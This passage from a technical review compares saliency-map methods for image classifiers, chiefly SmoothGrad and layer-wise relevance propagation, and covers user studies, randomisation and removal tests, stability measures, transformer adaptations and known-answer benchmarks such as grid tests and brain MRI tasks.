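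*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* compares how well saliency methods distinguish two objects in the same image, such as a cat and a dog, when the network can recognise both. For each method, a map was computed for each class and scaled from 0 to 1, and the difference between the two maps was plotted in red and blue. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects best and guided backpropagation worst.

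Better separation and less speckle can look the same in this plot. Suppose pixels on the cat average 0.6 in the cat map and 0.4 in the dog map, and each map has independent speckle with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between the maps then averages 0.2 on the cat, which is hard to see under speckle with a standard deviation of 0.28. If averaging cuts the speckle in each map to 0.05, the cat stands out clearly, although the two maps' averages on the cat are still 0.2 apart.

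Averaging over noisy copies of the input also made integrated gradients and guided backpropagation look more coherent. Adding noise to the training images had a similar effect, both for Inception and for a small MNIST network. The two effects were additive, so using both kinds of noise gave the most coherent maps. However, training with noise, like softplus training, produces a different network, so the cleaner map does not describe the original one.

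### SmoothLRP on VGG-16

Four years later, Raulf, Däubener and colleagues applied the same averaging to LRP on VGG-16 in *SmoothLRP*. They used 50 noisy copies per image and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They do not specify whether they added the noise to ImageNet-normalised pixels, which would make the noise level about 1 percent, or to pixels between 0 and 1, which would make it 5 percent. Both are well below the 10 to 20 percent recommended for SmoothGrad.

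They first compared plain and smoothed maps for a photograph of a castle with street lamps in front of it, using the 0-rule, the epsilon rule, the gamma rule and a composite. They described the improvements as minor. With smoothing, positive relevance covered more of the castle's structure, and neighbouring pixels had more similar relevance values. These changes were most visible with the 0-rule, as its link to the plain gradient would suggest. With the epsilon rule and the composite, only the smoothed maps marked one whole lampshade as irrelevant to the "castle" score. Smoothing also reduced noise below the castle with every rule.

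Raulf and colleagues then applied the composite to the first 300 images of the ImageNet validation set. Smoothing reduced background noise in almost all of them. In crowded scenes it tended to concentrate relevance on fewer parts of the image, and in one example it moved the focus elsewhere altogether. They think this helps to find the relevant parts, but a shift of focus could equally mean that the network treats the noisy copies differently from the original.

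Six survey participants chose the heatmap they thought better explained the image's label. They tended to prefer plain LRP where its map showed many details and edges, which smoothing often removed. The paper describes this correlation as strong but gives no coefficient. It also doesn't report how often participants preferred each method overall, so the survey can't establish a general preference for either.

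The weak noise may explain why the improvements were small. Stronger noise might have cleaned the maps further, but it could also have removed more of the detail that participants liked.

### The comparison with Bayesian LRP

Raulf and colleagues also compared SmoothLRP with Bayesian LRP, which Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2020) introduced in *How Much Can I Trust You?* Bayesian LRP varies the network's weights instead of the image. It treats the weights as uncertain, draws many plausible versions of the network and computes an LRP map for each. If the network was trained with dropout, leaving dropout on at test time produces these versions without retraining.

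The method then reports a percentile of each pixel's relevance. Suppose a pixel has a relevance of 1 in 90 of 100 sampled networks and −1 in the other ten. Its mean is 0.8 and its median is 1, but its 5th percentile is −1. A map of 5th percentiles is cautious because a pixel is positive only if about 95 percent of the sampled networks give it positive relevance. On the castle photograph, a lamppost had positive relevance under standard LRP but negative relevance in the 5th-percentile map.

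In Raulf and colleagues' comparison on one photograph, the median SmoothLRP map separated relevant from irrelevant areas in slightly more detail than Bayesian LRP. They concluded that modelling uncertainty in the weights explains a prediction no better than adding noise to the input, but a single photograph is too little evidence for such a general claim. The median is also the least distinctive output of Bayesian LRP, since Bykov and colleagues found it hard to tell from standard LRP. The low percentiles do differ from standard LRP, and they identified the most relevant pixels more accurately in Bykov and colleagues' tests.

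SmoothLRP can also produce percentile maps if the user keeps the map for each noisy copy instead of a running total. A low-percentile map then shows which pixels' relevance stays positive under input noise, but not how uncertain the weights are.

### Relevance variance and adversarial images

In a side experiment, Raulf and colleagues used the variance of the relevance maps instead of their average. They had noticed that relevance varied more across noisy copies of adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. If the attack requires finely tuned changes, noise may disrupt it, and the pixels whose relevance varies most may be the ones it depends on.

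The experiment had four steps:

1. They attacked the first 300 ImageNet validation images, and 253 of the attacks changed the network's prediction to a wrong one.
2. They attacked 20 other images and used these, with their clean originals, to choose a threshold on the average relevance variance.
3. They applied the threshold to the 253 adversarial images, and it correctly flagged 138 of them.
4. In each flagged image, they turned the 1,000 pixels with the highest variance white, and repeated this until the predicted label changed. This restored the correct label in 44 images.

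The threshold detected 55 percent of the adversarial images, and the repair worked for 17 percent. The detection rate means little by itself, because the paper does not report how many clean images the threshold would flag. A coin flip would flag about half of the adversarial images and half of the clean ones. The repair also lacks a control, such as whitening 1,000 randomly chosen pixels.

The experiment used the epsilon rule in every layer with $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, which is practically the 0-rule. It gives no evidence that the composites used for heatmaps would work as well. Raulf and colleagues call their results preliminary.

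### What looking at a heatmap can show

Viewers can see whether averaging has removed speckle from a saliency map, but not whether that speckle mattered to the network. They can also see whether the map changes with the class and whether it highlights something unexpected that deserves a proper test.

The 2017 coherence criterion assumes that the network relies on the object, which is sometimes false. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* describes a network trained on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97 percent accuracy in images without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. A map that outlined the dog would look coherent but be wrong, and a correct map would fail the criterion. The SmoothLRP survey has the same weakness, because a map can suit an image's label without showing how the network arrived at it.

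Maps that look alike can also differ in which pixels they mark as important. The same experimenters made maps for pictures of clothing using two networks, one trained on such pictures and the other on ImageNet. The VarGrad maps from the two networks had a structural similarity of 0.87 (a measure of visual resemblance where 1 means identical), but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.03. For SmoothGrad, the similarity was 0.46 and the correlation −0.01.

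People may not notice when a map misleads them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment in which 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

### Studies of what users can do with the maps

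Measuring whether a map helps people predict the network's output is a better test than asking which map they like. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 online participants and kept 723 after screening. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the network's output for new images without seeing any maps. Each person saw at most one kind of map, so what they learned from one method couldn't help them with another.

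In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves partly by the background. The second used two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third used two fox species that an ImageNet network often confused. The table gives participants' accuracy over three rounds of testing, divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps. Bold marks a statistically significant improvement. Grad-CAM makes coarse heatmaps from a late convolutional layer.

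| Task | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 | 1.15 | **1.20** | **1.34** | **1.22** |
| Leaves | **1.13** | **1.11** | **1.13** | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Foxes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad was the only method that helped people significantly in two tasks, which is the best evidence that its maps are useful. The evidence that smoothing itself helps is weaker, because SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient only on huskies and wolves. It did no better on leaves and slightly worse on foxes, where no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when two classes look alike in the highlighted regions. A map can show that a fox's ears mattered, for example, but not which feature of the ears did.

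Smaller studies have not found a reliable benefit. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with machine learning experience. The researchers chose SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM from a longer list because they gave the simplest maps that still focused on vehicles. In one task, participants decided which of two networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. Average accuracy was 68 percent without maps, 80 percent for people who saw SmoothGrad maps only while learning, and 49 percent for those who also saw them during the test. With about six people per group, neither difference from the no-map group was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even artificial maps designed to reveal the answer did not help significantly.

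In the user study for *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 54 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. They saw its predictions along with gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients maps. The median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds, whether participants saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps. Participants said they rejected faulty networks mainly because of wrong predictions, but people might rely more on the maps when they know less about the subject than these participants knew about dogs.

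Specialists gained little from the maps either. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from MRI scans. Each doctor judged a scan alone, then saw the network's prediction and finally a SmoothGrad map, which the researchers had chosen from 16 methods as the most faithful to the network. Average accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the prediction and 88.5 percent with the map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. Doctors changed only 13 of 759 decisions after seeing a map, nine of them correctly. They always saw the map after the prediction, so the study did not test the map's effect on its own.

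The doctors also rated from 0 to 10 how closely each map matched their clinical judgement. In two of the cases that Jin and colleagues illustrate, the map for a correct prediction averaged 3.1 and the map for an incorrect one averaged 4.1, so a plausible map did not guarantee a correct prediction. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians and found that attribution maps more often improved clinicians' perceptions of a system, while their effect on decisions was less clear.

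There appear to be no later user studies of SmoothLRP, so the six-person survey remains the only direct evidence of what people think of its maps. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* cites a 2020 experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which plain LRP maps improved participants' understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output for new images.

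## Tests of stability and faithfulness to the model

A heatmap can look convincing and still misrepresent the network. Researchers therefore also change the network's weights, the input or the way the input is encoded, and check whether the map responds as it should. Most of these experiments cover SmoothGrad and LRP separately, but two of them, an input-shift test from 2017 and a weight-randomisation test from 2024, also included LRP averaged over noisy copies of the input.

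### Shifting the input

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) argues that networks that behave identically should have identical saliency maps. The paper compares an MNIST network that takes pixels from 0 to 1 with a second network that takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The second network has the same weights, and its first-layer biases cancel the shift, so both networks produce the same activations, scores and gradients for every image.

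The plain gradient produced the same map for both networks. Gradient times input did not, because it multiplies the same derivatives by different pixel values, and LRP failed for a similar reason. SmoothGrad passed with the gradient, as the gradient did alone, and still failed with LRP because averaging cannot remove a difference that recurs in every noisy copy.

Whether LRP fails depends on the rule used in the first layer. Kindermans and colleagues used what amounts to the 0-rule. The table shows how three rules distribute a relevance of 1 over the inputs of a neuron with weights (3, −1), before and after the shift.

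| First-layer rule | Pixels (1, 2), bias 0 | Pixels (0, 1), bias 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −2) | (0, −1), and 2 for the bias |
| Flat | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Box | (0.75, 0.25) with bounds 0 and 3 | (0.75, 0.25) with bounds −1 and 2 |

The flat rule ignores pixel values, the box rule measures each pixel relative to bounds that shift with it, and nothing changes in the layers above. EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonGammaBox should therefore both pass the test, with or without averaging, as long as the user shifts the box rule's bounds along with the data.

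Another experiment added a checkerboard pattern to the images instead of a constant. The pattern can make SmoothGrad fail in software that sets the noise as a fraction of the input's range, because it may widen that range and so increase the noise. Using a fixed standard deviation for the noise avoids the problem.

A map that fails the test may still be correct, because a contribution is always relative to some reference, and after the shift a value of zero means white instead of black. Failure shows that the map depends on how the input is coded, which users may not know they have chosen. Passing the test proves little, since a blank map would also pass.

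### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a trained network should change when random weights replace the trained ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The parameter test re-initialises the layers from the top down and compares the maps before and after. The data test trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

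The plain gradient passed both tests, and SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially in the data test. Guided backpropagation failed the parameter test because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. Gradient times input gave a mixed result on Inception v3. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, because the method multiplies the gradient by the photograph. But the signed ranking of the pixels lost its correlation with the original almost at once.

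Adebayo and colleagues relied on LRP's equivalence to gradient times input instead of running LRP itself. That equivalence holds for the 0-rule and for the epsilon rule with a tiny $\varepsilon$, but not for the usual composites.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) makes a stronger case against rules that favour positive contributions. It shows that when the z-plus rule is applied through many layers, the product of the layers' matrices approaches rank 1. Differences in the starting relevance then disappear, and only the map's scale still depends on the layers above. The 0-rule does not converge this way. Averaging over noisy copies cannot restore the lost information, because it is already missing from each copy's map.

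### The dispute over randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended LRP in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Their first objection is that noisy maps score too well on the test. The test often measures the structural similarity of two maps, which depends on their covariance, and two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of zero. A method that returned fresh random noise for each network would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may come from that noise. Binder and colleagues expect SmoothGrad to have the same advantage to a lesser degree.

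They also object that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and random weights above them tend to preserve this difference. Their theorem considers two equally large groups of neurons, one with five times the activation of the other. If the stronger group's total contribution to a randomised neuron is positive, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it in at most about 6 percent of cases.

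Skip connections preserve even more. In their experiment, randomising one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34 left the class scores correlated with the originals because most of the signal bypassed that layer, so a faithful map should also stay similar. They conclude that the test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

These objections are convincing about the similarity scores, but they don't apply to the rank-1 argument, which concerns the z-plus rule's matrices and doesn't depend on a similarity measure. A user who needs to tell classes apart should still check that an LRP map changes with the class.

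In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to separate noise from real sensitivity to the model's weights. Their smooth version of the test randomises the layers from the bottom up and averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. With the z-plus rule, averaging LRP maps this way gives SmoothLRP. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, SmoothLRP's similarity scores were almost the same as those of LRP without averaging, so averaging over noisy inputs did not clearly change LRP's sensitivity to the weights.

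The gradient and SmoothGrad did worse with averaging, as expected if the noise objection is right. SmoothGrad was in effect averaged twice. If the noise level is the same each time, this is equivalent to ordinary SmoothGrad with 1.4 times the noise and many more noisy copies of the input.

But noise seems to explain only a small part of the difference between methods. Averaging reduced the largest gap in similarity from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If speckle were the main reason for the gradient's good scores, the gap should have shrunk much more, unless most of the speckle remained after averaging 50 copies. That much speckle is less likely to have remained, because Hedström and colleagues found that the scores changed little beyond 50 copies.

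They also propose a test that doesn't use a similarity measure. It compares the entropy of a map's histogram before and after randomizing the weights of every layer, on the assumption that a faithful map's entropy will increase. However, a histogram doesn't include pixel positions, so shuffling a map's pixels would leave its score unchanged.

The result of a randomisation test also depends on the task, so a method's pass or fail on one network is weak evidence of how it will do on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes networks trained on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed there, and both highlighted the relevant object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) still found that methods with an unmodified backward pass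 respond to random weights.

### Removing pixels

Removal tests check whether the pixels a map ranks highest matter to the output. In pixel-flipping, the tester deletes pixels in order from the highest-ranked to the lowest and records the class score after each step. A ranking is better if it makes the score fall faster.

Samek and colleagues ran this test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, inpainting the gaps so that the deletions left no obvious marks. They compared LRP with occlusion and with a smoothed form of integrated gradients, which averaged over five paths from random starting points near zero. This smoothed form is related to SmoothGrad but randomizes the starting points instead of adding noise to the image.

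Deleting the pixels chosen by smoothed integrated gradients made the class score fall by far the fastest at first, but the fall then stalled. In one example, a photograph of a mountain dog lost most of its class score after 10 percent of its pixels were deleted, yet it looked almost intact. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, and deleting them produced something like an adversarial image. Deleting the pixels chosen by LRP lowered the score more steadily, until no evidence for the class remained.

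Which method did better depends on the purpose. An early fall in the curve is more useful for finding what could disrupt the network, while a steady fall is more useful for finding which parts of the dog the network recognised. The area under the curve does not show this difference. LRP was also much faster, producing 204 maps per second on VGG-16 compared with 5.8. At that rate, SmoothLRP with 20 copies would produce about ten maps per second.

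In their 2022 defence of LRP, Binder and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with patches from a blurred copy, which removes texture but keeps the colours. Several LRP variants and guided backpropagation, which all modify the backward pass, clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The main comparison does not include SmoothGrad, so it does not show whether these methods also beat a gradient averaged over noisy inputs.

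Guided backpropagation hardly responds to the network's weights, yet it still finds regions whose removal lowers the network's accuracy. One explanation is that trained networks rely on prominent edges and textures, which a method can find with little information about the class. If so, a removal test may favor a method just for detecting prominent features well.

### Retraining after removal

Deleting pixels also creates images unlike any in the training data. Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, describes the objection that the score may then fall because the image is strange rather than because it lacks important information.

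Hooker and colleagues designed their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), to deal with this. It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed fraction of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop indicates a better ranking.

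The control removes pixels at random. On ImageNet, a network trained with 90 percent of the pixels removed this way still reached about 64 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent on intact images. Much of the accuracy lost in a removal test without retraining may therefore come from the network not having been trained on such images.

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad took more computation but did not improve on the methods it was applied to. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad did much better, and only they beat the random ranking. The benchmark did not include LRP.

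This is the clearest evidence that how the noisy maps are combined matters more than averaging them. The squared and variance versions keep pixels whose large derivatives cancel in the signed average. If such pixels tend to carry information about the class, removing them should lower a retrained network's accuracy.

ROAR also has a weakness, because it evaluates a newly trained network instead of the one the map explains. For example, a classifier may recognise a bird only by its beak, although the wings would have been enough. A correct map highlights the beak, but the retrained network learns to use the wings and loses little accuracy, so the map scores badly. The new network can also learn the class from the shape of the removed region, such as the bird-shaped hole left when a map outlines a bird exactly. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label is lost with the highlighted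 pixels, which makes it better suited to studying the data than to studying a particular network.

### Infidelity and sensitivity

The infidelity scores in the comparisons of FusionGrad and soft pullbacks come from a measure that Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) defined in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It subtracts a random change $I$ from the input and checks how well the map $\Phi$ predicts the effect on the score:

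$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The choice of $I$ can determine which map has the lowest infidelity. If $I$ is the same Gaussian noise that SmoothGrad uses, the optimal map has the same weights as C-LIME's linear fit, so it is the expected SmoothGrad map. For the ripple function $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ at $x = 0$, with $\sigma = 0.05$, the raw slope of 6 has an infidelity of 0.062, compared with 0.005 for the smoothed slope of 1.22. If $I$ removes square patches instead, a different map is optimal.

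The formula also puts LRP at a disadvantage because it treats the values in a map as slopes. For $f(x) = 3x$, lowering $x$ from 2 to 1.5 reduces the output by 1.5. The formula predicts this drop correctly from the gradient, which is 3. But the LRP relevance at $x = 2$ is 6, the whole contribution, so the formula predicts a drop of 3. Comparing infidelity scores for SmoothGrad and LRP is of little use unless the relevance is first divided by the input or the test removes a stated fraction of each contribution.

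The companion measure, maximum sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most a distance $r$. A map that never changes scores perfectly, so a low value is useful only alongside evidence of faithfulness. When the input moves, the averaged map changes by no more than the maps of the noisy copies change on average. With unlimited copies, the averaged map's maximum sensitivity is therefore at most the average of the plain map's maximum sensitivity over the noisy inputs. This also holds for LRP, because the argument uses no property of gradients.

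LRP maps have less instability for smoothing to remove. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) measured the correlation between an image's maps before and after adding noise to the image. They used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a noise level of 2.5 percent, which has little effect on the network's output. Their LRP composite used the box rule in the first layer and the z-plus rule above it. The second row of the table is for a network trained with weight decay, softplus activations and a curvature penalty to make its maps more stable.

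| Network | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Training for stability | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The experiment did not include SmoothGrad, but we can roughly estimate the effect of averaging. Suppose each map consists of a stable part and an independent fluctuation, and two single maps have a correlation of $\rho$. Two averages of $n$ maps then have a correlation of $n\rho/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$. Averaging 20 copies would raise the gradient's correlation from 0.32 to 0.90, about the same as for single LRP maps, and would raise LRP's from 0.91 to 0.995.

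On these assumptions, one pass of LRP already provides most of the stability that SmoothGrad adds, so SmoothLRP can improve little on it. The calculation is approximate because the measured maps use absolute values and real fluctuations may not be independent. SmoothGrad's usual noise is also four to eight times as strong as the noise in this test.

LRP's maps may be stable partly because the z-plus rule tends to make them insensitive to the upper layers, and therefore less faithful to the model. An edge detector's map would also be stable under weak noise, even though it doesn't describe the network.

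Tan measures a looser kind of consistency, whether another network can learn to predict the maps from the images. To score well, maps of the same digit must also resemble each other more than maps of different digits. On MNIST, SmoothGrad raised the gradient's score from 0.241 to 0.514 and that of gradient times input from 0.196 to 0.415. LRP without smoothing scored 0.203.

LRP's closeness to gradient times input suggests a rule similar to the 0-rule. If so, smoothing would probably help it about as much. But learnability is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned the image itself as the explanation would be easy to learn and would vary with the digit, yet its explanations would contain no information about the classifier.

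### Manipulated heatmaps

Deliberately chosen changes to an image are a harder test of stability than random noise. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry is to Blame* that imperceptible changes to an image can turn its heatmap into an arbitrary target picture while leaving the class scores almost unchanged. The attacks worked on LRP as well as on gradient methods, so LRP's stability under random noise does not protect it against them.

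Dombrowski and colleagues traced the weakness to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves. In their 2020 paper, they show that the change in a gradient map is at most the largest curvature, measured by the size of the matrix of second derivatives, times the length of the path from the original image to the altered one. Smoothing the score lowers the curvature where the gradient changes abruptly, and also forces an attacker to change the maps of many noisy copies at once. They describe averaged maps as naturally more resilient but not completely safe. An attacker who knows the noise level can average over noisy copies while designing the attack.

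The 2019 paper proposes a defence that takes less computation because it needs only one backward pass. It replaces ReLU with softplus only when computing the map. For a single neuron, this nearly reproduces SmoothGrad's average slope, which is SmoothDiff's expected gate, $\Phi(z/s)$. The slope of softplus with sharpness $\beta$ is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, and with $\beta = 1.7/s$ the two slopes differ by no more than about 0.01. In a deep network the match is only approximate, as with SmoothDiff.

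An opponent can also alter the network instead of the image. Researchers have retrained networks to give the same predictions on real data but misleading saliency maps, for example to hide a lender's use of a discriminatory feature. Adding noise to the input may not prevent this, because the noisy copies do not resemble real data. Whoever trains the network could therefore control its gradients on those copies without changing its predictions on real data.

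### Transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks from 2014 to 2019. SmoothGrad runs on a transformer without changes, but LRP needs new rules because a transformer multiplies activations by one another. An attention layer outputs a sum of values $v_i$ weighted by attention weights $a_i$, and both the values and the weights depend on the input. Gradient times input assigns the full product $a_i v_i$ to the weight and again to the value, so the total relevance doubles.

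Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard spread, causes the opposite problem. Multiplying its input by a constant leaves its output almost unchanged, so the gradient-times-input scores across this layer sum to roughly zero.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *AttnLRP*. Their method splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors and passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged. For vision transformers, they also apply the gamma rule in linear layers to reduce noise in the maps. In their removal tests on vision and language transformers, AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives, including SmoothGrad. Those tests share the weaknesses of other removal tests, and AttnLRP's own developers ran the comparison.

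The later transformer experiments don't settle whether combining SmoothGrad with LRP helps. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on the transformer PVT in 2025, but alongside soft pullbacks instead of LRP. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* averaged LRP over noisy images on Swin-V2-Tiny, but measured how quickly the averages converged, not whether they matched the network's behaviour. A direct test would compare AttnLRP with and without averaging over noisy copies, using the same images and removal procedure for both.

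## Tests where the correct answer is known

Comparing the map with a known answer tests it more directly than removing pixels or randomising weights. The experimenter finds or builds a task in which one region of the input determines the output, then measures how much of the map falls inside that region.

Like the visual coherence criterion, such a score penalises an accurate map if the network relies on the background. It also doesn't account for which parts of the region are marked, so a map that marks one arbitrary pixel of the right object can score as high as one that marks exactly the parts the network relied on.

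### Objects in photographs

In 2019, Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside a box drawn around the object. They explained the predictions of VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and of a shallower network, CaffeNet, on about 10,000 from Pascal VOC, where photographs often contain several kinds of object. To check that the networks relied on the objects, they covered either the box or everything outside it with a mean colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more, most clearly for small objects. The networks therefore relied mainly on the object, though not necessarily on it alone.

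The table gives the average share inside the box for objects that cover at most a quarter of the image.

| Method | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LRP composite with $\alpha = 2$ and a flat first layer | 0.307 | 0.397 |
| 0-rule in every layer | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.212 | 0.312 |
| Alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ in every layer | 0.163 | 0.306 |
| Uniform map | 0.100 | 0.128 |

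The composite did best on both datasets, but it still placed 60 to 69 percent of its positive relevance outside the boxes. Some of that relevance may fall on context that the networks used. The comparison does not include SmoothGrad. The most similar method in it is the 0-rule, which scored lowest of these methods on ImageNet.

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark applies the same idea to computer-generated scenes of simple objects. A network answers a question about a scene, such as the colour of a particular sphere, and the correct region is the outline of that object. LRP also did well on this kind of task, using the single rule that Samek and colleagues preferred to a mixture of rules.

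### Grids of photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, using photographs that the network had classified individually with at least 99 percent confidence. They then explained the score of one class and measured the share of positive attribution that fell in that class's quarter of the grid. A uniform map scores 0.25.

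On VGG19 and ResNet152, maps of the input from the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients scored close to chance. LRP scored highly with the epsilon rule in the top layers, the z-plus rule in the convolutions and the box rule in the first layer, but its score depended heavily on the rules. With the gamma rule in the convolutions, it located the correct quarter poorly for values of $\gamma$ up to 0.01 but well for larger ones, including the commonly used 0.25.

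Rao and colleagues attribute this to the signs of the relevance values. Near the output, even simple methods give the correct quarter positive values. LRP rules that favour positive contributions preserve those signs down to the input, and the score counts only positive values. LRP can therefore score well while leaving out the inhibitory effects in the lower layers.

The correct answer in the grid test is uncertain because the network processes all four photographs together, so a dog in one quarter may raise the score for a similar breed in another. In a stricter version, DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutions separately and has its own classifier, so the other three cannot influence its score. Gradient methods and LRP placed almost all their attribution in the correct quarter in this version, but when two opposite corners held photographs of the same class, Grad-CAM highlighted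 both, although only one could affect the score.

LRP's success on DiFull depends on how the network is written. Rao and colleagues added a layer in which two extra neurons collect activations from the disconnected photographs and cancel each other exactly. The network's outputs didn't change, but the z-plus rule assigned nearly all the relevance to photographs that had no influence on them. This is the same weakness as in the earlier two-layer example, so averaging over noisy copies would not help.

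### Blurring the map or averaging over noise

The same paper also tests blurring a map after computing it once, which takes less computation. Blurring combines the values of neighbouring pixels for one input, whereas SmoothGrad combines the values of one pixel across many noisy inputs. Speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels, so blurring reduces it directly. SmoothGrad removes only the speckle that comes from derivatives fluctuating between similar inputs.

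Blurring has a clear meaning for gradient times input. In a bias-free ReLU network, the products sum to the class score, so their sum over a patch of pixels is the patch's net contribution according to the gradient. If the products for four neighbouring pixels are 3, −2, 4 and −1, the patch contributes 4, and a blurred map shows it as modestly positive instead of showing alternating signs.

Rao and colleagues compared blurring with SmoothGrad on VGG11 and ResNet18, using gradient times input and integrated gradients. The blur had a standard deviation of about 32 pixels. SmoothGrad used 15 noisy copies and the best of several noise levels between 1 and 30 percent. Blurring was clearly better at locating the correct quarter in three of the four combinations of network and method. It also needed no extra passes through the network, while SmoothGrad multiplied the computation by 15.

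The exception was gradient times input on ResNet18, where blurring did not help. Nor did it help on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation. This supports the paper's explanation that batch normalisation centres activations on zero and so scrambles the signs of individual contributions, which means that summing neighbouring values no longer gives a useful result.

The size of the blur explains much of its advantage. If the speckle were independent from pixel to pixel, a blur this wide would reduce it as much as averaging about 13,000 values, compared with 15 for SmoothGrad. But it also spreads a single bright pixel into a spot about 76 pixels wide, a third of the width of each photograph. The blurred map is still good for finding an object, but poor for telling whether its eye or its ear mattered. This loss of detail hardly affects the grid test score, which depends only on which quarter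 of the grid the map highlights.

The comparison also omits SmoothGrad with plain gradients. Blurring signed gradients would be harder to justify because their signs depend on context and useful values could cancel.

### Brain scans with a known signal

On brain scans, SmoothGrad did well and LRP did badly. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used about 45,000 MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They left the scans unaltered and controlled what the networks had to predict. Their tasks ran from a single region to patterns spread across the brain:

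1. **One region.** The targets were ten measurements, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. Raw measurements also reflect head size and ageing, so the researchers subtracted the part that they could predict from measurements of other regions.
2. **Two regions.** An "artificial disease" combined a high value in one region with a low value in another, for example a large gyrus rectus and a small caudate.
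3. **Scattered lesions.** The target was the total volume of white matter lesions, and the correct region was each person's own lesion map.
4. **Brain age.** The network predicted age from the scan. No correct region exists for this task, so the researchers compared the most highlighted regions with 17 that a meta-analysis had linked to ageing.

For the first task, Siegel and colleagues trained more networks with the target region hidden. For the caudate, the share of variance the network could predict fell from 88 percent to 3 percent. It fell to almost zero for the other targets too, except the brain stem, where it was still 31 percent. Some tasks were hard even with the whole scan. For the second artificial disease, the network was 80 percent accurate, while always answering "healthy" would have been right about 75 percent of the time.

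The main score was the share of the map's absolute values inside the correct region. For single regions, two other measures were how often the target was among the three highest-ranked regions and how often the map had false positives. A false positive was a value more than 2 cm from the target that exceeded the 99th percentile of the values within 2 cm of it.

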